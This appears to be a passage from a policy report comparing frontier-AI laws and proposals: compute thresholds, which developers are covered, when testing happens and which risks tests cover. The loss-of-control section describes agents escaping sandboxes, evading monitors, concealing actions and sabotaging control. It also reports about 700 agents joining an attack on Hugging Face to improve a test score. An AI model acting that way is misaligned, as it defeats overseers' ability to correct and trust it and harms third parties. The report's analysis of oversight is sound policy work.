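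| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside the company | Before internal or external deployment | Government safety standards | Secretary of Commerce | Emergency orders almost at once; most duties after 18 months |

### Example: Northmere's failed test under each proposal

*Northmere, the imaginary developer, is again three weeks from launch with the same biological-weapons result and the same filter, which stops nine out of ten dangerous requests. Over the past three years the company has earned $6 billion and spent $12 billion on AI. Each proposal is law and fully in effect.*

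Anthropic's framework would let Northmere launch on schedule. Northmere would have to publish the test result in a system card, which might be embarrassing enough to make it fix the filter. If it launched anyway, the evaluator might not publish a review until after the next risk report, perhaps five months later. If the evaluator found significant risk, the agency could then seek a fine, block Northmere's next release or, in an extreme case, restrict this model, if legislators had included those remedies. Anthropic's draft bill would let Commerce go to court sooner, but the department would have to convince a judge that the danger was imminent, and Northmere would reply that nine out of ten requests fail.

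The July version of the FRONTIER Act gives the government an earlier warning. Northmere's IVO already has access to its systems. Once the IVO decides that its last favorable finding no longer holds, it has seven days to tell Commerce. Northmere then has seven days to propose a fix, and the IVO has another seven to give its opinion. If everyone uses the full time, these steps take up all three weeks before the launch. If the IVO thinks a catastrophe is imminent, it must refer the case within 72 hours to the Secretary, who can suspend the release for 45 days. If the IVO thinks the danger is serious but not imminent, Northmere can launch despite a bad report. If the company had spent $9 billion instead of $12 billion, it would have no IVO, only a yearly audit of whether it followed its own framework.

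Trahan's revision keeps verifiers and a power to block a launch. It also allows stronger state laws, so California could pass its own rule forbidding the launch.

Under the MONITOR Act, Northmere could not launch until it had an outside assessment and the regulator's approval. The company would probably improve the filter and test it again before applying, since a refusal would delay the launch more than the repair would.

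The SAFE AI Act would probably have caught the problem sooner. Government evaluators would have tested the model before Northmere's staff started to use it, without relying on the company's testers to find the weakness. If the standard required a filter that stops 99 percent of dangerous requests, the model would fail and the Secretary could block it, but the model might pass if officials had settled for 90 percent.

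OpenAI's blueprint would put the result into a report that buyers could compare with reports from Northmere's competitors. If Northmere failed the procurement gate, it could lose its government contracts, but it could still sell the model to everyone else unless another rule prevented it.

### Where the bills stand in Congress

The House sent the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) to two committees the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In August, one of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, pushed for a September markup, in which a committee amends a bill and votes on it. He also wanted to add language on containing models after the Hugging Face attack (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

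By mid-September, members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). On September 16, Trahan and Beyer led a bipartisan group that urged House leaders to act immediately (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*). A day later, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 bills committees had approved over the summer had reached the House floor. House committees were evidently willing to work on AI, but the bills were delayed at the next stage, where party leaders decide what gets a vote.

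On September 10, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week. Sponsors introduced an American AI Security Act on September 18, according to Jordan Mills. By December, however, Hashim and colleagues counted only three serious frontier AI bills, including one from the Senate, Schiff's. They described the SAFE AI Act, a House draft, as the only bipartisan bill of the three.

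Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections, Hashim and colleagues report, so from January the party of Trahan, Schiff, Beyer and Jacobs will choose which bills get hearings and votes. Any bill the current Congress has not passed lapses when its term ends on January 3, 2027. The sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills, and could merge the three or settle on one.

Like most bills, these proposals would need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and President Trump, who promised in September not to support calls for "guardrails", could veto any that passed. Republican support therefore still matters after the change of control. The strictest bill has one Republican sponsor so far, Maloy, who said that it would give companies clear rules, bring in "an outside set of eyes" and leave room for Utah to set its own safeguards.

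## Which developers and models should be covered, and from what stage?

Even the strictest bill in Congress would achieve little if it didn't cover the most dangerous model. Legislators can define what a law covers by the compute used in training, the company's size, or the model's capabilities in tests. Most laws and proposals use compute, often together with company size, because nobody can measure a model's capabilities before the model exists.

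### Training compute

CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, explains that compute thresholds are appealing because models trained with more compute are usually more capable than others of the same type, and because regulators can define, measure and verify compute fairly easily. A high threshold also exempts small developers, since the largest training runs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Caputo (2025) adds that regulators can see which companies are scaling up by tracking the resources they need, and can roughly predict how capable the resulting models will be.

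A developer can estimate the figure before training starts. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rule of thumb for large "dense" language models, in which every parameter helps to process every token:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words and word fragments in the training data. The factor is six because running each token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how the parameters should change takes about four more.

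Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU's threshold of 10^25. Doubling the parameters raises the total to 1.8 × 10^25, above the threshold. With the same data, a model would need about 1.1 trillion parameters to reach the threshold of 10^26 in the American state laws.

Developers can also calculate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. Given the Commission's figures for Nvidia's H100 chip, 10,000 of these chips running at half their peak speed would reach 10^25 operations in about 23 days and 10^26 in just under eight months.

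Adding up training compute is easier than deciding which compute to include. The Commission counts the compute used to generate private training data with another model, even for samples the developer throws away. It doesn't count safety tests, failed experiments, or the training of a larger model from which the developer distills a smaller one. SB 53 does not mention generated data. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that states with the same threshold could count compute differently, so that one state's law would cover a model that another's did not.

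### The EU Act, SB 53 and Anthropic's proposal

| | EU AI Act | SB 53 | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10^25 | Over 10^26 | Over 10^25 |
| Company size | No test | Over $500 million in total revenue, for most duties | Over $500 million in AI revenue, or over $1 billion a year on AI research and development |
| Capable models below the compute line | The Commission can designate them | Not covered | Not covered, though a capability threshold may follow |
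| Who can change the threshold | The Commission | The legislature | Left open; an agency would review the criteria every year |

The tenfold difference in compute greatly changes how many models are covered. A list by the research group Epoch AI, with entries up to about mid-2025, contains 33 models that probably exceeded 10^25, and Epoch could not rule out another 22. Only xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had estimates above 10^26, and Epoch called the Claude estimate speculative. It put OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, which would have made it a model with systemic risk in Europe but not a frontier model in California. When SB 53 passed, the Carnegie Endowment reported that analysts thought only a few models exceeded California's threshold.

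Those numbers were expected to rise quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 (10 to 80 across plausible scenarios) and more than 200 by the start of 2030. GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecast between 103 and 306 models above the European threshold by the end of 2028.

These figures are rough because companies often don't publish their training compute. When Epoch has to infer it from a model's test scores, its estimate is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A regulator could not enforce a precise threshold from such estimates, so it needs the company's own figures. Even those may be inexact. The Commission accepts an error of 30 percent, so a developer that reported 9 × 10^24 in good faith might have used 1.17 × 10^25.

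The size tests also measure different things. SB 53 uses only revenue, so a startup that had raised billions of dollars but sold nothing could train a model above 10^26 operations and owe only the law's lighter duties. Anthropic's alternative test, based on research spending, would cover it. A Michigan bill has no compute threshold. According to the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, it would cover anyone who had spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model.

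### Why a fixed number ages

A compute threshold goes out of date in two opposite ways. As companies spend more on compute, ordinary models exceed the threshold, and the law covers developers that are no longer near the frontier. Better training methods also let developers reach the same capability with less compute, so a model as dangerous as those the law was written for can stay below the threshold.

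If the compute needed for a given capability halved every eight months, a capability that required 10^25 FLOP would require 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP two years later. Most current estimates put the decline at a faster rate. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates that the requirement falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

| Fall in the compute needed for the same capability | What 10^25 becomes after two years |
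|---|---|
| Half every eight months (illustration) | 1.25 × 10^24 |
| 3 times a year (low estimate) | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| 60 times a year (high estimate) | 2.8 × 10^21 |

The last figure is far below the 10^23 that the Commission uses to recognize any general-purpose model. It assumes that the fastest estimated rate continues for two years, which may well not happen. But the range is so wide that a legislature couldn't sensibly write a schedule of automatic reductions into law. *The Closing Window* warns that if a single consumer chip were eventually enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible.

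Governments have mostly worried about covering too many models. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany pushed for a higher EU threshold to ease the burden on local companies. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the Commission can change the threshold without new legislation but had not committed to doing so by April 2026, when tens of models were expected to pass it within months.

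The threshold should rise over time if a law is meant to follow the most advanced models, and fall if it is meant to control a particular danger, such as help with a biological weapon. California chose to follow the most advanced models. The text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updated definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, so that the law keeps applying to developers "at the frontier". The legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose a catastrophic risk too, and that this may require another law.

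### Compute spent after pretraining and at use

Early compute thresholds were set on the assumption that pretraining, the long first run on a huge body of text, used about 99 percent of a model's training compute. By mid-2025, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, industry observers estimated that later training used 10 to 20 percent and expected that share to grow. This change makes total training compute harder to calculate, but it does not create a gap in the law because the EU Act and SB 53 both count later training.

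Neither law counts inference compute, the compute a model uses to answer a question. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics, though it was almost certainly below the threshold in SB 1047, the bill California's governor vetoed that month. Giving such a model more time to think improves its results on many tasks without further training.

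Ansari (2026) writes in *Beyond Training* that a capability requiring 10^26 training operations in a model that answers at once might require only 10^24 in a model that makes many attempts or reasons for longer. Ansari presents this as a possibility, not a measurement, but it would put the second model below every threshold in the table.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes measuring models by a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute. This would reflect a model's abilities better than training compute alone, but it would be hard to use as a legal threshold. Customers choose how long to run a model after it is trained, so the same model could be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another. Regulators would also have to monitor how people use models, which intrudes on privacy far more than counting the chips in a training run.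 Ansari concludes that training thresholds remain useful as a first screen but cannot govern what happens after training.

### Measured capability

The EU Act already defines systemic risk partly by capability. Its strictest duties apply to models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Using more than 10^25 FLOP of training compute only creates a presumption that a model belongs to this group. A developer can try to rebut the presumption with test results or forecasts, but not by citing its safeguards, because the Commission considers that a dangerous model still poses a risk even with good safeguards.

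The Commission says that "most advanced" does not refer to a fixed level, so a model could drop out of the category when competitors overtake it, even though it could still do as much harm as before. A threshold tied to a specific ability, such as giving a novice expert-level help with a weapon, would avoid this.

But a specific capability threshold creates a worse problem if it determines whether the law covers a developer at all. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that developers would have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, since finding one would bring new duties. Experts also disagree about which abilities matter and how to measure them. Regulation is partly meant to settle those questions, so a law that applies only after they are answered would come too late.

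Anthropic suggests adding a capability threshold later, as the compute needed for dangerous models falls. Developers would have less incentive to avoid testing if the law already required every large developer to test and used the results only to decide which models need closer examination. This would still miss small developers whose models cross the capability threshold, because they would not be required to test.

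### Example: three developers under the combined rule

*Northmere, the imaginary developer from earlier examples, has annual revenue of $2 billion, all from AI, and a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. Tarnwick, an imaginary startup, earns $40 million a year, spends $200 million on AI research, and has published the weights of a model with 200 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. Pellbrook, also imaginary, earns $800 million a year from AI products. It obtains a copy of Northmere's model and fine-tunes it with 3 × 10^24 operations.*

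Anthropic's combined rule covers Northmere, which exceeds both the compute and the revenue threshold. So do SB 53 and the EU Act.

Tarnwick's model took 1.8 × 10^25 operations to train, which exceeds Anthropic's compute threshold, but the company is too small for the rule to apply. California's SB 53 does not apply either, because the model is below its threshold of 10^26. The EU Act would cover the model if Tarnwick offered it in Europe, even if the weights were published. Even at the slowest estimated rate of progress, the model could match one that needed 1.6 × 10^26 operations two years earlier, which would have been above California's threshold. If Tarnwick published the weights, anyone could download the model, and it could not be recalled.

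Pellbrook is harder to classify. Training its finished model took more than 3 × 10^26 operations in total, but Pellbrook performed only 1 percent of them. Anthropic's framework covers companies that "develop AI models requiring more than" 10^25 operations and does not specify whether the original developer's operations count. SB 53 appears to exclude Pellbrook, because a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough compute to pass the threshold.

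In the EU, a company that adapts someone else's model normally takes on the developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Northmere's model, that limit is 10^26 operations. If Northmere kept its compute figure secret and Pellbrook could not estimate it, the limit would fall to a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24, and Pellbrook would be only just under it.

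The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents the one-third rule as a way to spare most adapters. But fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the original training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), and Ansari notes that it can remove a model's safeguards. The amount of compute an adapter uses is therefore a poor guide to how much more dangerous the model has become. This matters most when the adapter has its own copy of the weights, because the original developer can then neither monitor nor reverse the changes.

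### The case for regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the law should target large AI companies more than individual models. Their sample rule would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. A covered company would have to manage the risks of all its frontier AI work.

Some dangers come from how a company operates rather than from a model's properties. A company might fail to protect a valuable training method from foreign spies, miss an employee who sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish an internal check. Other dangers come from a combination of models. A capable agent might lack secret information about biological weapons that a weaker model at the same company has, and the two together could be more dangerous than either alone. Dozens or hundreds of small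 models working together could also be as dangerous as one large model, though none of them would cross a compute threshold.

Companies also change more slowly than their products. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI with finance, where US law often regulates institutions because their products change quickly and a failure in their procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. Drug regulation focuses on individual products, which suits an industry where products are developed slowly and don't become more dangerous after they leave the factory.

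This matters even for a company that SB 53 already covers. The company's framework, transparency reports and incident reports only have to deal with models trained using more than 10^26 operations. If a large developer's small reasoning model causes a serious incident, the law encourages a report but does not require one. Anthropic's proposal is closer to company regulation, since a developer's risk reports would have to cover every model it offers to outsiders.

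A company might try to avoid a spending threshold by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labor law already have ways to treat related firms as one, and that such evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few large developers. They have no good answer for a company like Tarnwick. They write that if dangerous capabilities spread well beyond the largest firms, regulating companies would still be necessary but might not be enough. A government could then strictly limit who may possess powerful models, but they warn that this would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation.

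Most duties are therefore better applied to companies than to individual models, because they then cover a large developer's smaller models, its security and its internal use. The law would still need a way to cover a dangerous model from a small developer. The nearest existing example is the European Commission's power to designate models below the compute threshold.

### When should the tests take place?

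Testing before release makes the most sense for misuse risks, because a few vetted employees are much less likely to build a weapon with a model than someone among millions of customers. Testers can also examine the filters as customers will encounter them. If the developer plans to publish the weights, testing before release is the last chance to prevent harm, because the developer can't recall them afterwards.

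For loss of control and automated R&D, the danger begins when a company uses the model on its own systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a model with hidden harmful goals that its developer uses to build new models or to monitor its own security. If outsiders tested that model only before its release, the damage might already have spread to its successors. The Hugging Face attack also supports testing before internal deployment, because it came mainly from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

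Existing law is weaker when developers use models internally. SB 53 requires no transparency report for this use. Developers must only send the state confidential summaries and have a framework that explains how they review risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company.

The EU's rules start earlier. The Commission treats a model's life as starting with the main pretraining run and expects developers to assess its risks continuously from then on. A developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross 10^25 FLOP, which can be before training starts. But the Act applies only to models that companies place on the EU market. The Commission's guidelines count internal use as placing a model on the market if that use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights in the EU. A model used only to research its successor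 might not be covered. Ansari cites a legal analysis that finds only narrow exceptions for internal use, but says that how the duties would apply in practice has yet to be worked out.

Requiring an outside test before any internal use would be impractical. Training produces many intermediate versions, and a company's researchers have to run them to find out what they can do. Ball and Ramakrishnan also note that a model's abilities are hardest to judge during training, so the earliest tests would be the least informative. It would be better to require a test when the company lets a model work with little supervision or gives it access to important internal systems. Before that, rules on containment and monitoring would do more good than an outside test.

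Testing at regular intervals avoids having to decide what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust models, combine them and connect them to new tools, and SB 53 lets each company describe how it decides when a change is big enough to require a new report. Regular testing also picks up abilities that users discover after release. Its weakness is the gap between reviews, as with Anthropic's six-monthly risk reports. Anthropic accepts that faster progress may require shorter intervals. Ball and Ramakrishnan would add a disclosure whenever a company makes a major decision between reports, whether or not it calls the result a new model.

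For the largest developers, the strongest arrangement would combine a test before extensive internal use, a check before release and a regular review of all their models. If the model had changed little since the first test, the release check could be much shorter, because testers could concentrate on the public filters, the last round of fine-tuning and the tools that customers could connect.

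## Which risks should the tests cover?

An outside tester with a few weeks to examine a model cannot check for every possible harm, so legislators have to choose which risks the tests cover. Anthropic's framework lists four areas: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated R&D that could speed up the other three. Anthropic chose them because it considers the possible harm severe, hard to reverse, and plausible in the near term. The evidence is strongest for cyberattacks, growing for loss of control, and mixed for biological weapons. Automated R&D is a separate problem because it causes no harm by itself.

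### Biological weapons

Making a biological weapon takes practical laboratory skill that textbooks rarely teach. A model might supply that skill to someone without training, or help a trained scientist make a more dangerous weapon. Anthropic treats biology as a special case because a released pathogen copies itself, spreads from person to person and evolves. A small attack can therefore grow without further action by the attacker.

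The cheapest tests compare a model's answers to difficult laboratory questions with those of experts. In the Virology Capabilities Test, which the nonprofit SecureBio and its partners published in 2025, expert virologists averaged 22 percent on questions matched to their own specialties. OpenAI's o3 model scored 44 percent.

An uplift trial comes closer to the real danger by comparing how many novices complete a task with a model and how many complete it with only the internet. The research group Active Site ran one with 153 novices in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025, using harmless stand-ins for the dangerous work. About 5 percent of those with a model completed the core tasks, and about 7 percent of those without one did, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

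The two results are compatible, because a model may know more than most experts while a novice still cannot turn its advice into working experiments. But a regulator can learn little from either result about the models of late 2026, which are far more capable. Uplift trials will continue to have this weakness because they take months, and the developer has often replaced the model by the time they finish.

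### Offensive cyber operations

A hacker can use a model to find flaws in software, write code that exploits them and move through a victim's network. A model running as an agent may also do all of this alone. Testers give the model real or specially written software to attack, or a simulated network to break into, and record how far it gets without help.

Claude Mythos Preview's 181 working attacks on Firefox show how strong this ability has become. There is also evidence of misuse. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organizations and succeeded in a few cases. People chose the targets, but the model did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the work.

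A company might still be right to release a model that scores high at finding software flaws, because defenders need that ability too. The danger also depends on how quickly defenders can fix the flaws. Anthropic wants governments to fund their cybersecurity agencies to handle 10 to 100 times as many flaw reports as they do now, each in under seven days. If the agencies managed that, the same test score would represent a smaller risk.

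### Loss of control

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU Code of Practice, describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. An agent might pursue its task in a way nobody authorized, conceal what it is doing, and use its access to other systems before anyone notices. In the worst case, it could copy itself to outside computers or sabotage the work meant to control its successors.

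Testers need to know whether a model could do things like escape from a sandbox or get past a monitor, and whether it would. To measure ability, they instruct it to do these things. To measure inclination, they give it an ordinary task with an opportunity to cheat and count how often it cheats. The second kind of test is less reliable if the model can tell it is being tested.

Some models clearly exceed their instructions. The best evidence comes from accidents during tests meant to measure something else, above all the July attack on Hugging Face, which about 700 agents joined without being told to. This is still far from the catastrophe the laws describe. Nobody has shown that a model could withstand a determined effort to shut it down, and the agents in the July attack were trying to get a better test score.

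### How the lists differ

| | Anthropic's framework | EU Code of Practice | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattack by a model without oversight | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Help for a human hacker | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, with a "cyber weapon" |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
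| Automated R&D | Yes | As a source of risk | No | No |
| Harmful manipulation | No | Yes | No | No |
| Discrimination, child abuse material, concentration of power | No | As examples to consider | No | No |

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) covers expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, but covers cyberattacks only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. Humans directed the 2025 hacking campaign, so the bill might not cover a much larger attack of the same kind. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, closes most of this gap by adding cyber weapons, though it does not define that term. It also replaces "expert-level" help with help that "is not publicly available", which may be easier to prove.

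Both texts also apply their thresholds, such as $1 billion in damage, to a single incident, which excludes most harm that builds up slowly. If a model helped criminals take $1,000 from each of two million people, the losses would total $2 billion, but a court might treat them as two million separate incidents.

The EU Code sets no such number. Signatories must always assess four risks: weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation means using persuasion or deception to distort what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do. Signatories must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The examples they must draw on include discrimination, child sexual abuse material and concentration of power.

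But a risk counts as systemic under the Code only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities. A developer could argue that discrimination doesn't qualify, since much weaker models discriminate too. Developers must set measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities for the four specified risks, but may use looser criteria for any other risk. The Center for AI and Digital Policy objected in 2025 that the third draft of the Code had made assessing risks to fundamental rights optional. The final text requires developers to consider these risks, but still lets them conclude that a full assessment is unnecessary.

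### Example: four findings about one model

*Outside testers report four findings about a new model from Northmere, the imaginary developer. It can build attack tools that would let a human hacker shut down a power grid. It can shift many people's political opinions in a short conversation. It ranks women's job applications below identical ones from men. It also doubles the speed of Northmere's own research.*

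Probably none of these findings shows a catastrophic risk under SB 53, because a person would direct the attack on the grid. The first would probably count under the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's framework covers the first and the fourth. The EU Code would require Northmere to assess the first two fully, consider whether the third poses a systemic risk, and treat the fourth as a possible cause of loss of control.

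### The case for a short list

The main argument for a short list is that testing time is scarce and should go to dangers that cannot be remedied afterwards. If a model wrongly rejects a job applicant, the company can compensate her and change the model, but no such remedy exists for an epidemic.

Testing time is limited. Under the European Commission's Code, 20 business days is a suitable minimum for most risks and test methods, and testers should have a relevant doctorate or equivalent experience. At that minimum, one team testing for four risks in turn would need 80 business days, or about four months, and testing for 24 risks would take it nearly two years. Several teams can work at once, but each new subject requires its own experts.

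A short list of risks also limits officials' power. Anthropic suggests that an agency might act only on listed violations, not on its own assessment of risk, and that no developer should suffer for reasons unrelated to the listed risks. Without these limits, an administration could hold back a model because it disliked the model's political answers. Lists of harmful content can be broad. China's assessment rules, for example, cover political subversion as well as discrimination and privacy.

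Supporters' argument that tests already exist for the most serious dangers is weaker than their others. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) identifies self-improvement, loss of control, cyberattacks and weapons as areas without agreed evaluation methods. Tests exist in all four areas, but competent testers may use different ones and disagree about which scores are dangerous. If a legislature included only risks with settled tests, it might not be able to include any.

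### The case for a longer list

In the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, Miranda Bogen and two colleagues warn that badly designed outside assessment could neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. A company whose model passed four tests for catastrophic risks could advertise it as independently tested, even if nobody had checked how it treats teenagers or job applicants.

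Expert opinion gives some support to a longer list. *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 AI experts, who judged that 18 of 24 kinds of risk had at least a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophic outcomes within five years. These estimates are subjective, and experts who study AI risk may be more worried than others. The experts considered competition between developers one of the five most severe risks, but no test of a single model could detect it.

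Experts also expect outside assessment to help with risks other than weapons. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports a survey in which 76 specialists rated 27 possible measures. More than 60 percent agreed that third-party audits before release would be effective in each of the four areas studied, including discrimination and bias. This was their expectation two years ago, and nobody has since tested it on a compulsory scheme.

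Some members of Congress also want broader coverage. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed requiring developers above a compute threshold to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before release (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). The harms evaluated would include significant erosion of civil liberties, labor markets and economic competition (LegisLetter, *S. 2938*). In October 2026, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the commerce committee, proposed principles to address catastrophic risks "and other AI harms" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*).

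Testers could measure which office tasks a model performs well, but its effect on employment would depend on how employers used it. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would also require yearly reports to Congress, and evidence about jobs would be more useful there than in a decision on whether to release one model.

### Would a test or a rule on use work better?

*A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* treats this as a question of where to intervene. Critics of rules for models argue that such rules can obstruct useful products while doing little to prevent harm. The paper calls many of these criticisms compelling but does not try to settle the dispute. Where to intervene differs from one harm to another, as four candidates for a longer list show.

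**Harmful manipulation** is the strongest candidate, because testers can measure persuasion directly by asking people for their opinions before and after they talk to a model. In a study published in *Science* in 2025, researchers tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. But a changed survey answer doesn't show that a model could distort an election. The danger also depends on who runs the model and how many people it reaches, so rules on political advertising and fake accounts would also be needed.

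**Harm to children** takes several forms. Before release, testers can pose as a 13-year-old and check whether the model gives instructions for self-harm. Testing whether a model can produce sexual abuse images of children is harder, because producing them is a crime in the United States even for safety testing, so testers must use indirect methods such as searching the training data. Emotional dependence may develop over months and varies with the product's memory, age checks and parental controls. Rules for companies that offer chatbots to children can address those features directly.

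If a federal testing law left out children, states could still protect them as long as they remained free to act. The statement that accompanied Amodei's essay leaves child safety to the states. According to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the July version of the FRONTIER Act would preserve state laws protecting minors.

Testers can easily detect a simple form of **discrimination** by submitting pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name and comparing the scores. Auditors of hiring tools often use an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 20 ÷ 30, or 0.67. But this ratio depends on the employer's instructions, cutoff score and applicants, none of which exist when the developer releases a general-purpose model. Auditing the finished hiring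 tool is therefore more informative than testing the model at release.

Rules on use can fail too. Bogen and her colleagues cite New York City's 2021 law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs qualify. When researchers checked 391 employers, they found audit reports from 18.

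**Concentration of power** is the risk least suited to testing before release. A small group that wants to seize or keep power normally needs the cooperation of soldiers, officials and technicians, and AI agents could replace some of them. Testers can check whether the public version of a model refuses to help plan a coup, and they can search for a hidden loyalty to its developer. But the people most able to abuse the model may have a version that refuses nothing. Better protection would come from rules on who can use such versions, records of their use that outsiders can inspect, and limits on government use. Both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act exclude risks from the lawful activity of the federal government, so neither would help much if the government were the danger.

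A law with mandatory testing could therefore add manipulation to Anthropic's list if the tests improve. The other three risks mainly need rules on how AI is used, though simple tests for bias and for conversations with children are cheap enough to require as well.

### What would it mean to fail a test of automated R&D?

Automated R&D differs from the other three areas because success does not directly harm anyone. A model that designs better AI systems is doing what its developer wants, but it could shorten the time between a model that can barely help with a weapon and one that can help a great deal, while people review less of the work. Anthropic's definition covers research in any key domain that could amplify the other risks, so it could also include automated biology.

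Testers can give a model research tasks, such as making a training program run faster, and compare its results with those of human researchers. METR found in 2025 that the length of software tasks that leading models could complete half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019. But a high score on separate tasks does not reveal how much faster the whole company works. If the tasks follow one another, and people do the rest at their old speed:

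overall speedup = 1 ÷ (share left to people + share done by AI ÷ AI's speed)

If AI does half the work ten times faster, research as a whole goes only 1.8 times faster. If it does 90 percent of the work at that speed, research goes 5.3 times faster. A tester who knows how well the model performs but not what work people still have to do cannot tell which case applies.

Companies' own impressions are also unreliable. In an experiment METR ran in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers took 19 percent longer to finish tasks when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence about present models. But the programmers' error is still a reason for testers to measure the speedup themselves.

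Legislators would then have to decide what counts as failure. Anthropic's framework could let an agency act on a significant risk of catastrophe. For automated R&D, the agency would have to identify a weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control that the research might lead to, and the company could reply that the dangerous successor model did not exist yet.

A limit on speed would avoid that argument. Google DeepMind once used a doubled pace of research as a threshold, and the SAFE AI Act draft includes growth limits. But research also speeds up when a company buys more chips or hires more people, so the regulator would have to separate the model's contribution from the effect of the added chips and staff.

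Treating the result as a trigger for safeguards would be more practical. Once a model could carry out long research projects without review, its developer might have to keep complete records, have people approve each major training run, and test each new model before letting it work on the next. The developer would fail if its model passed the threshold without those safeguards. An outsider can check the safeguards more easily than the pace of discovery, and the developer can correct a failure without making its model less capable.

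The result should also change how often testers return. If research speed triples, the six months between Anthropic's proposed risk reports would bring as much progress as 18 months did before.

### Who could revise the list?

A list of risks written in 2026 will probably omit something important. California's yearly review of SB 53 covers only the definitions of frontier models and developers, so the legislature would have to change the law's list of risks.

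The July version of the FRONTIER Act is similar. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the compute and spending thresholds, which would reduce the number of companies covered, but could not add a risk to the list. Testing methods would be easier to update. Each independent verification organization would have to explain how it would keep its methods current, and would lose its license if they became obsolete. Expert panels on particular risks could advise on licenses, but the bill gives them no role in changing the list.

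The EU has the most flexible arrangement, since signatories to the Code must look beyond the four specified risks and consider new ones that the AI Office tells them about. The independent experts who led the chapter's drafting recommended regular reviews, such as every two years, with immediate updates only in rare emergencies. The Code also requires developers to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their models have reached so far. Those estimates could give officials time to prepare a test before they need it.

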